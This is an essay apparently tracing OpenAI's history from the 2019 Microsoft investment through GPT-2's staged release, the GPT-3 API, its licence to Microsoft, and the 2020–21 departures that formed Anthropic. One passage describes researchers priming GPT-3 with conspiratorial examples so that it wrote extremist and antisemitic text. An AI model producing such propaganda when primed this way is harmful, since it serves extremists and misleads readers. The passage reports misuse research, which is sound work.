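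OpenAI probably had few alternatives to Microsoft for funding on this scale. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's billion made up 85% of what the limited partners had contributed. If that share counts the full billion, the other limited partners had put in about $176 million. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been raising $500 million in 2018, according to GeekWire.

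Microsoft took longer to persuade. In 2016 it had won OpenAI away from Amazon with what Altman called a "$50 million compute donation" over three years. In 2017 Musk and then Altman asked for far more, to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest graphics chips. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. Early in 2018 Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

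In March 2018 Altman sent Microsoft his plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers emphasized this email. Scott testified that he had been thinking of his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk, and that he learned at a dinner with Altman later that year that Hoffman was investing in the new company. His account is plausible, but Hoffman could not consent on behalf of the other donors.

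By June 2019 Scott wanted the deal, mainly because of Google. In a 12 June email to Nadella and Bill Gates, now heavily redacted (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*), he wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" while the leading laboratories competed over game-playing stunts. Then they used the infrastructure they had built for the games to train language models, and he found that Microsoft could not easily copy the results.

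Scott's example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft had Google's template for the model but still took about six months to train it, because its machines and software were inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott could see the effect in Google's search results and Gmail's sentence suggestions. He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain "why I want us to do this".

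Scott and Hood made a similar case to Microsoft's board that month. Scott warned that "gaps in experience and talent" would make it slow and risky for Microsoft to build its own program without OpenAI. He also thought Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer so demanding that Microsoft would learn what to build by serving it. Google had such customers in its own laboratories. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to do the work itself, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than other approaches of the time.

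GeekWire warns that the exhibits are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims. The witnesses also had reason to be careful, since a verdict for Musk could have cost OpenAI and Microsoft up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). The June email is better evidence than the testimony or the press release, because Scott wrote it to his bosses five years before Musk sued. In the press release, Nadella promised to keep AI safety "front and center". The readable parts of Scott's email do not mention safety, though so much is blacked out that the omission proves little. They do show that Microsoft was trying to catch up with a rival. OpenAI was now taking most of its capital from a company that had joined the kind of competitive race the Charter warned against.

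### The supercomputer

Microsoft announced the first machine in May 2020, after it had been running for some time. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, the companies built it within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

An ordinary cloud service divides its computers among thousands of customers running unrelated jobs. Training a large language model is a single job spread over many chips, which must keep exchanging results as the model's parameters change. If the connections between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting, and adding more chips helps less and less. A laboratory therefore needs a machine whose chips, network and coordinating software are designed together. Scott had found that Microsoft lacked these things when it tried to copy BERT.

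Within a year of Scott's email, OpenAI had used Microsoft's hardware to train GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-large. Both sides had what they wanted from the deal, since OpenAI had a machine that it could not have paid for from donations and Microsoft had learned how to build one.

Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door". He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it was outsourcing much of the development of its core technology.

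### One supplier, one investor, one licensee

OpenAI depended on Microsoft more than Microsoft depended on it, since Microsoft had other businesses. Before the deal, OpenAI had played the cloud companies off against each other. It had left Amazon for Microsoft in 2016, partly over Amazon's terms, and then taken its Dota work to Google when Microsoft thought the price too high. After July 2019, OpenAI needed Microsoft to agree to build the capacity for any larger training run, and could no longer threaten to go elsewhere.

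Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud supplier, its main source of capital and its preferred route to customers, which gave it more influence than any one of those roles would have. A laboratory that quarrels with its cloud supplier can normally ask its investors for money to move, and one that falls out with an investor can live on its sales for a while. OpenAI's managers did not need a threat from Microsoft to see that a serious quarrel over any one of these roles would have become a quarrel over all three.

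In February 2021, while the two companies were negotiating the second investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Some of this was ordinary salesmanship from a company seeking $2 billion, but it was also a change from eighteen months earlier, when OpenAI had said it did not want to build a product because doing so would be a distraction.

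The pressure was clearer by 2022. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach it to justify the next investment, and Murati confirmed in a deposition that he had told her the same. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort. Anthropic's founders had already left, so this pressure cannot explain their departure, but it shows how an investor without a board vote could affect what a laboratory worked on.

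Microsoft's influence had limits. The company never had a voting seat on the nonprofit's board, and the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 without consulting it. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for its approval. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company seldom asks its largest investor to approve something it expects the investor to refuse. Microsoft's executives were uneasy about how the relationship looked. In October 2020, shortly after OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, they discussed the idea that "we are effectively owning" OpenAI, according to notes from the meeting.

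### The reported veto over mergers

One of the approval rights directly affected the Charter. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarized Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which drew on private documents including Dario Amodei's notes from his years at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the notes show that Amodei's top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations was the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and help it instead. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

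This is a second-hand report of notes by Amodei, who was not a neutral participant. He also wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and he now runs a competitor. But the veto also appears in an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits. The memo gives Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, with votes in proportion to what each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none of them could pass without its approval.

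The rule could give Microsoft a veto without mentioning Microsoft, which might be why a senior researcher learned of it late. Investors often ask for a say over mergers, so the term may not have been aimed at the Charter. Amodei's notes are the only source for the claims that he had made the clause his first demand and that nobody told him about the veto until the deal was closing. If the notes are accurate, the people negotiating for OpenAI either did not see the conflict or did not raise it with him.

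In 2019 the laboratory most likely to come close to AGI before OpenAI was probably one of Google's, and Microsoft was investing because it feared falling further behind Google. If Google's researchers had been careful and two years from success, the Charter would have called on OpenAI to help them. Microsoft would then have had to approve a merger that handed its main AI partner to the company it was trying to catch, and it would have had a strong reason to refuse.

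OpenAI's investors had signed away the right to complain if a merger cost them money, but a partner whose approval was needed could still withhold it. Neither GeekWire's account of the memo nor the court order explains whether the Charter or the approval right would have prevailed, and OpenAI never tested this.

Even with the veto, OpenAI could have kept part of its promise. It could have stopped competing, or shared its safety research with the other laboratory, without a merger. Moving its staff and models across would have been harder, and its exclusive agreements with Microsoft might have hindered that even if no merger was involved. So the veto left OpenAI free to offer the kinds of help that would have harmed Microsoft's interests least.

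Tech Brew quotes Altman only on safety in general and includes no reply from him about the veto. He told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

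## How did GPT-3 become OpenAI's first product?

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it had nothing to sell and no plan to change that soon. It wrote that it could "today" create the most value by developing new technologies, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". By July it had a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and a plan to license some of its technology, but it still thought that building a product "would mean changing our focus". On 11 June 2020 it launched its first product, an API through which customers could use GPT-3 and related models. OpenAI (2020) now called commercial products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed" and said that the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus".

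Strictly speaking, OpenAI did not break a promise. In 2019 it used the words "believe", "hope" and "intend", and neither the Charter nor the agreements investors signed ruled out products. But a researcher who joined that spring could reasonably have expected to work there for years before anyone mentioned customers.

The larger of the two changes came in July 2019, when OpenAI gave up on waiting for AGI before earning a return. It still had to decide whether to do any of the selling itself. On launch day, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI could not succeed in its mission "without doing things like this along the way" (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). He also borrowed a line from Walt Disney about making money to make more movies.

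### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI had been far more guarded with its previous language model, GPT-2, which it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. When it wrote about familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released only a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the size.

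Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among those who wrote the post. They called the decision an experiment and said they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew that other laboratories could copy the work, and hoped to give researchers time to discuss what to do about such models.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. It called its approach "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions over time so that people could study each one before the next came out. OpenAI thought many other groups could already train a model about as good. It also shared the two largest versions privately with researchers studying misuse.

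The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had shown people news articles written by the model, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out the model's better articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

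OpenAI nevertheless released the full model on 5 November. In a further Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI argued that releasing the full model added little risk, because it was barely more convincing than the August version, which was already public. Other organizations had also published larger models since August, so withholding this one would have achieved less than before.

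Meanwhile, OpenAI had been looking for misuse of GPT-2 on forums where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports some talk of misusing the model, mostly from people who did not understand the technology well, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. The paper attributes the talk to the press coverage in February and says it had died down by mid-May. This is decent evidence about amateurs and spammers but poor evidence about governments and organized criminals, who do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

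OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but it did not think this was good enough to use alone. If one post in 100 on a website were synthetic, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both synthetic and human posts would mostly flag human ones. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

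Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language, some of whom thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI wanted publicity. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected responses from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI it was doing "the opposite of open" and obstructing other scientists' attempts to reproduce its work. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, since withholding a good model made it seem more impressive and let the company talk about saving the world. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's decision, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

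The critics were mostly right about the immediate danger, as far as anyone could observe. OpenAI later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It is harder to say whether the nine-month delay helped society prepare, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The delay did give outside researchers time to test the larger versions before the public had them.

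In the November 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to get convincing text out of GPT-2 reliably, which gave people a reason to build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale. They called this a "substantial threat", because "easy-to-use interfaces can enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors". In June 2020, OpenAI launched an easy-to-use interface to a much better model. OpenAI's version had controls that Solaiman and colleagues presumably did not expect from a malicious developer, and the case for the API depends heavily on how well those controls worked.

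### A model that needed only examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every word.

The usual way to make a language model do a particular job was fine-tuning. A company collected thousands of labeled examples of the job and trained the model further on them, which changed its parameters and produced a specialized version. GPT-3 could often do the job from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it, with no change to its parameters. A user might type several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word. GPT-3 would write the French for that word because it was the most likely continuation. Between 10 and 100 examples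 usually fit in the prompt.

GPT-3 generally did better when given more examples. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. With many examples, it matched or beat specialized models that also answered without looking anything up. It did worse on some reading tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In another experiment, people found it harder to tell a model's news articles from real ones as the models got larger, even though they spent longer trying.

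This way of using the model was probably the main reason OpenAI changed its mind about products. In 2019, a language product would have meant collecting data and training a separate version for each kind of customer, which would have changed the focus of a research laboratory. With GPT-3, one model could serve both a law firm and a game studio, and each could describe what it wanted in plain English. Brockman told Vanian that customers would need "no machine learning expertise". The product was more or less the research model with an interface added, and OpenAI said many of its own teams used the same interface.

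The costs also favored turning GPT-3 into a product. Training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. The largest GPT-2 had needed only tens of petaflop/s-days. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, they could not afford to train the model again. Once trained, though, it could write 100 pages for a few cents' worth of electricity. Electricity is only part of the expense, and OpenAI described its large models as very expensive to run. But a laboratory that has already paid to train such a model has a strong reason to find customers, especially if it wants to train a bigger one.

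The paper's list of contributions ends with the line "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Clark led the work on ethical impacts. These roles don't show who wanted to sell GPT-3. The post that launched the API has different authors: Brockman, Mira Murati and their colleague Peter Welinder. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it had at first seen GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system". OpenAI was explaining why it had not filtered more toxic text out of the training data, so the remark is somewhat self-serving, but it fits the timing and suggests that the people who built GPT-3 did not set out to build a product.

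### What customers could and could not do

Through the API, a customer's software sent a prompt over the internet to OpenAI's servers, which sent back text, so the model never left OpenAI's control. The API started as a free private beta, meant to last two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The first users included the legal technology company Casetext; Latitude, which made the text adventure game *AI Dungeon*; and Reddit, which was exploring whether the API could help moderate content. Microsoft was not selling the API, though Altman hoped it eventually would.

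OpenAI gave GPT-3's strong models to a few people first and then to more, whereas it had released GPT-2 to everyone, starting with a weak model and following with stronger ones. Developers had to request access to GPT-3, and OpenAI approved both the customers and their planned uses.

Before an application went live, it also had to pass a production review. OpenAI asked who would use it, how risky it was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how "open-ended" it was. An open-ended application lets people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, which makes it the easiest kind to abuse. Developers could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length, or restricting the application to certain topics.

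OpenAI said that it would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. It later listed intentional deception and other uses that caused physical, emotional or psychological harm, as well as applications with too few safeguards. (Its description of the production review comes from a page last updated on 18 September 2020, so the review may not have existed in that form in June.)

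### Was an API safer than open release?

OpenAI gave several reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. The first was that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. OpenAI also argued that publishing GPT-3 would mainly benefit large companies, because hardly anyone else could run such a big model. Finally, it could restrict an API if people found harmful uses for it, but it could not take back a published model. OpenAI wrote that it seemed "inherently safer" to start with a few users and add more over time.

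This argument is mostly convincing as a comparison with open release. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could retrain it on propaganda, remove any filter and keep using it forever, and OpenAI would probably never know. An API operator can see what people type, block an account, change a filter for every customer at once, and withdraw the model.

But OpenAI's point about large companies weakens its point about safety. If few people could have run GPT-3 on their own machines, then few amateurs could have misused a published copy, at least until computing got cheaper. The API made the model available to people with a laptop and no technical knowledge, the people Solaiman and colleagues had worried about. It posed less risk from well-funded misusers than open release would have, but could pose more from unskilled ones if its controls failed.

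Besides releasing GPT-3 openly, OpenAI could have withheld it from almost everyone, as it first did with GPT-2, while letting selected researchers test it. The API was riskier than that. OpenAI argued that it would learn things from real customers that it could not learn in a laboratory. This turned out to be true, although the customers' users bore some of the harm.

An API gives a developer control over a model only while the model stays on the developer's server. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing it, and someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). An API also doesn't prevent rivals from training a similar model, as several groups had done with GPT-2 within months.

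Another objection is that a company selling access to an API earns more by approving more customers and reviewing them faster. By March 2022 OpenAI had ended its waiting list, so people in supported countries could sign up and start quickly. It said it had become better at detecting misuse. That may well be true, but 2022 was also the year of the revenue target tied to Microsoft's next investment, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each consideration mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that safety and profit could conflict, since more powerful systems take longer to test, which delays profits. It pointed out that they can also coincide. Its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its alignment research, were overwhelmingly popular with developers.

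Outsiders also could not inspect GPT-3 as they could GPT-2. They could send it prompts and read the answers, but not examine its parameters or training data. OpenAI gave some academics access, but in September 2020 the program had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. OpenAI decided who got in and favored research on fairness and representation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, raised the concern that testers might seem to risk losing their access if they published unflattering results. It suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

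### The extremism tests

The first substantial outside study of misuse came from that academic program. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could write material useful to violent extremists. They worked at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism, which had also studied GPT-2 for OpenAI.

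To get extremist text from GPT-2, the researchers had needed a large collection of manifestos by mass shooters and 10 to 12 hours of training on a modest rented computer. The trained model could write convincing manifestos, but everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. With GPT-3, they only had to write prompts. When they asked it plain questions about QAnon, the American conspiracy theory, its answers were mostly neutral and accurate. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers at the top of the prompt and asked again, it answered like a believer. GPT-3 also extended threads from a neo-Nazi forum in several voices and wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English instructions.

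The study shows clearly that GPT-3 made this kind of text much easier to produce. It does not show how often the model succeeded, because McGuffie and Newhouse published examples instead of scores. To avoid picking only the best, they took each example from the first or second attempt. They did not measure whether the text would persuade anyone, but they recommended a survey to find out.

They called OpenAI's preventive measures "strong" and worried more about copies of GPT-3 without safeguards. This gives some support to the API, but their prompts tested the model, not the safeguards. They had approved access and did not describe trying to get a propaganda tool through OpenAI's review. The Stanford report warned that testers would depend on OpenAI for access, and these researchers did, although their findings about the model were unflattering.

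### *AI Dungeon*

*AI Dungeon* gave the safeguards a harder test. Players typed what their character did, and the model wrote what happened next. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using the public version of GPT-2 and attracted 100,000 players in the first month. Latitude switched the game to GPT-3 in July 2020. From the game's early months, players had complained online that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

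OpenAI required most API customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude, the maker of *AI Dungeon*. Players could type anything into the game, and OpenAI's own guidelines classed such open-ended applications as the riskiest kind. OpenAI was also using the game in its marketing.

OpenAI said that a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were using the game to generate stories about sexual encounters with children. It told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of such stories in early 2021 and contacted OpenAI itself. Each company has an obvious reason to say that it noticed first. According to Latitude, OpenAI then changed its content policy to ban the material and told Latitude to either build its own filter quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which Latitude thought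 would ruin the game. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut it down if it did neither.

The hurried filter wrongly flagged phrases like "8-year-old laptop", and Latitude wrongly banned some players. Some players were banned for passages that the model had written. It produced them because both Latitude's additional training data and OpenAI's original model contained unsafe material. Employees also read players' private stories until August 2021, when Latitude ended the practice after complaints about privacy.

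Nobody has published a count of the stories involving children. A player who found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021 and analyzed 188,000 of them. He found that 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. His figure comes from word matching on a sample that nobody else checked, and it covers all sexual content, most of which may have involved only adults. Still, it shows that the behavior OpenAI's standard filters were meant to prevent was common in one of its best-known applications nine months after the game began using GPT-3.

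The case supports both sides of the argument about APIs. While *AI Dungeon* ran on the public GPT-2, OpenAI had no technical means of intervening. Once the game moved to the API, OpenAI could threaten to cut off its only supply of models, and when OpenAI used that power, Latitude changed its product within weeks. But OpenAI had held the power for nine months before using it. It had waived the filters, had no adequate monitoring, and by Latitude's account did not yet have an explicit rule against the content.

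### The misuse that OpenAI did not expect

In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had expected mainly political disinformation, and had limited the length of the model's output to make long misleading articles harder to produce. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Customers also misused the model in other ways, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to respond where it had no clear policy, which matches what happened with *AI Dungeon*.

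These are useful admissions, and the surprises support OpenAI's view that it could learn from real customers. But OpenAI did not say how many customers it had, how it counted an "actor", or how many it thought it had missed, so several hundred could mean that the monitoring worked well or that misuse was widespread. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, which would have helped outsiders judge which was true.

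### The license to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services". It said the deal would not affect existing or future API customers, who could still build applications with GPT-3, and that it would also offer later models through the API.

Wired described the deal as an exclusive license to the "underlying algorithms", though OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "exclusive". The two descriptions are compatible if Microsoft was the only outside company that could have the model itself and build it into its own software. An API customer could build a business on GPT-3 but could not run a copy on its own computers or take one to another cloud provider, and it might have to compete with a Microsoft product that used the same model. Anyone with enough computing power could still use the published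 paper to train a similar model.

Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI had already given it an exclusive one-year license to one unnamed model. It is unclear whether the GPT-3 deal used that right or was a new agreement. Either way, OpenAI was now licensing technology to Microsoft, as it had planned in July 2019, and also selling a product, which it had said it would rather avoid.

The license also complicates the safety argument for the API. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft's products would go through the production review, or whether it could withdraw the model if Microsoft misused it. If the license was exclusive in the way Wired described, OpenAI could no longer publish GPT-3 without undoing that exclusivity. In June OpenAI had kept the model private partly for safety and partly for revenue. From September it probably had a contractual reason as well, which would have applied even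 if the model proved harmless.

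## Who left, and what safety work remained at OpenAI?

On 29 December 2020, about three months after licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. OpenAI (2020) credited him with setting its research direction alongside Sutskever, and said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI had told its staff at a meeting earlier that month, where Amodei thanked Altman and said that everyone there shared the goal of safe AGI. Altman wished him and his co-founders well. People on both sides of a negotiated exit are usually this polite in public, so these remarks are poor evidence of how they got on.

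The handful who left included at least eleven people. Jack Clark and Chris Olah both said on Twitter that they were leaving. Olah led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what a neural network is doing internally. Over the following weeks, readers of a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, found more names on social media and LinkedIn. The group had planned its exit together, and according to the Wall Street Journal account reprinted by To Vima, Daniela Amodei led the negotiations with the lawyers.

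### Anthropic's first five months

Anthropic dates its founding to "the beginning of 2021". It registered in California on 3 February, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). On 28 May, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president, it announced its first large funding round. The round raised $124 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit had raised from all its donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

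Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" to develop large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". To recruit, Anthropic also listed its team's earlier work on both scaling and safety, including GPT-3, the 2018 analysis of computing trends, interpretability, and training models from human preferences.

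Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, a form that OpenAI's for-profit arm took in 2025. Anthropic incorporated in Delaware, where such a company must tell its stockholders every other year how it is serving the public benefit. AI Business pointed out that nobody audits or certifies these reports. In California, the same term refers to a kind of nonprofit, which could not have paid Anthropic's investors anything.

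### The leavers

An asterisk marks the seven people whom EA Crux Project's *Jan Leike* names as Anthropic's founders. "Winter" means the winter of 2020–21; the exact month is uncertain.

| Name | Role at OpenAI | Kind of work | Left | Destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei* | Vice president of research | Scaling and safety | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei* | Vice president of safety and policy | Safety, policy and operations | December 2020 | Anthropic |
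| Jack Clark* | Policy director | Policy | Winter | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah* | Head of interpretability | Interpretability | Winter | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown* | Lead engineer on GPT-3 | Scaling | Winter | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish* | Research lead | Scaling | Winter | Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan* | Consultant, not an employee | Scaling | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Benjamin Mann | Technical staff | Scaling | Winter | Anthropic |
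| Tom Henighan | Technical staff | Safety | Winter | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | Unknown | January 2021 | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Research scientist | Policy | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Kamal Ndousse | Technical staff | Unknown | Winter | Anthropic |
| Danny Hernandez | Researcher | Computing trends and policy | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Catherine Olsson | Software engineer | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps earlier | Anthropic |
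| Paul Christiano | Head of alignment | Alignment | January 2021 | Alignment Research Center |
| Jacob Jackson | Unknown | Unknown | Winter | His own project, same.energy |

The labels for kinds of work are rough, because Dario Amodei had run OpenAI's safety team before he became research director, and several of the others had moved between safety and scaling. AI Business counted eleven former OpenAI employees at Anthropic, including Olsson but not Olah. It said most had left OpenAI in December or January, so one or two may have left at another time.

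Christiano was the most senior safety researcher to go somewhere else. On 27 April he announced that he was working full-time on a new nonprofit for alignment research (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). A few days later, in *AMA*, someone asked him why so many people had left OpenAI at about the same time. He answered that he mainly wanted to do more theoretical work, and would probably have left sooner if his colleague Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. But he said the timing was not entirely a coincidence, because many of the people he talked to at OpenAI were leaving, which gave him less reason to stay. He told TIME much the same in 2023.

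The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there.

### What share of the staff left?

Excluding Kaplan, Hernandez and Olsson, the table lists thirteen employees who left that winter. This roughly matches the Wall Street Journal's account that the Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees".

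OpenAI's size at the time is much less certain. It had about 100 staff in March 2019. For 2020, Gomega's *OpenAI employee growth* repeats a figure of 120, while SQ Magazine's *How many people work at OpenAI* gives 250. Neither 2020 figure is reliable, and SQ Magazine's figure of 45 employees for 2017 conflicts with the 60 reported by the Wall Street Journal's reporters.

OpenAI's alignment team had seven members in autumn 2020, according to a job advertisement by Christiano (2020), who led the team, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, gave the same number for the time of the split. By August 2022, four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic, according to Hilton (2022), in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Christiano left in January 2021, so the team lost between one and three members that winter.

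Readers objected that Hilton's count was accurate but misleading, because many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern about safety worked as engineers or managers. Hilton then added that the count was not meant to give "a complete picture of the Anthropic split".

A wider estimate has to use figures from 2022, when Hilton counted about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Together they made up around half of the organization, so alignment and policy researchers were about 15.5% of everyone at OpenAI. If the proportion was the same at the end of 2020, there were between 19 and 39 of them. Six of the thirteen people who left worked mainly in these areas: Christiano, Olah, Henighan, Clark, Askell and Daniela Amodei.

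| Group | Size at the end of 2020 | Left that winter | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | 120 to 250 (weak sources) | 13 (fairly firm) | 5% to 11% |
| Alignment team | 7 (firm) | 1 to 3 | 14% to 43% |
| All safety and policy staff | 19 to 39 (a guess) | 6 (fairly firm) | 15% to 32% |

On these numbers, safety and policy staff left at about three times the rate of the staff as a whole. That ratio is the same whether OpenAI had 120 people or 250, but it would change if safety and policy had made up a different share of the staff in 2020 than in 2022. If their share in 2020 had been 30%, the two rates would have been much closer.

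These percentages understate the loss of senior staff. In about two months, OpenAI lost its heads of alignment, interpretability and policy, and the vice president responsible for safety and policy. By 2022, Karnofsky, the director with a brief for safety, had also left the nonprofit's board, though Helen Toner, who shared many of his concerns, had joined it.

### What OpenAI kept and added

Jan Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, around the time Christiano left. That spring, Christiano said that the alignment team still existed under its new leader, Leike, and that OpenAI now had some similar efforts elsewhere. He still thought it was a good place to do this kind of research, though he warned that he was less well informed than he had been a few months earlier.

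Leike inherited a research plan from Christiano, who had divided the team's effort into three parts in the 2020 advertisement. About 20% went into applying basic alignment methods to the API. Another 60% went into tasks that were too hard for people to check unaided. For example, the team was training models to summarize texts that its human trainers had no time to read, and it used weaker models, each working on a shorter passage, to help supervise the stronger ones. The last 20% went into more conceptual questions, such as how to supervise a model that has knowledge its overseers lack.

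Christiano thought having a product helped his team. Customers were already using GPT-3, so its failure to do what they wanted "matters to OpenAI's bottom line". This gave the company a commercial reason to pay for at least some alignment research, and the team could test its ideas on a working system. OpenAI had much less commercial reason to pay for the parts of the plan that no customer would notice.

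Interpretability did worse. Hilton wrote that most of OpenAI's work on it stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team stayed, but most had moved to other subjects by 2022.

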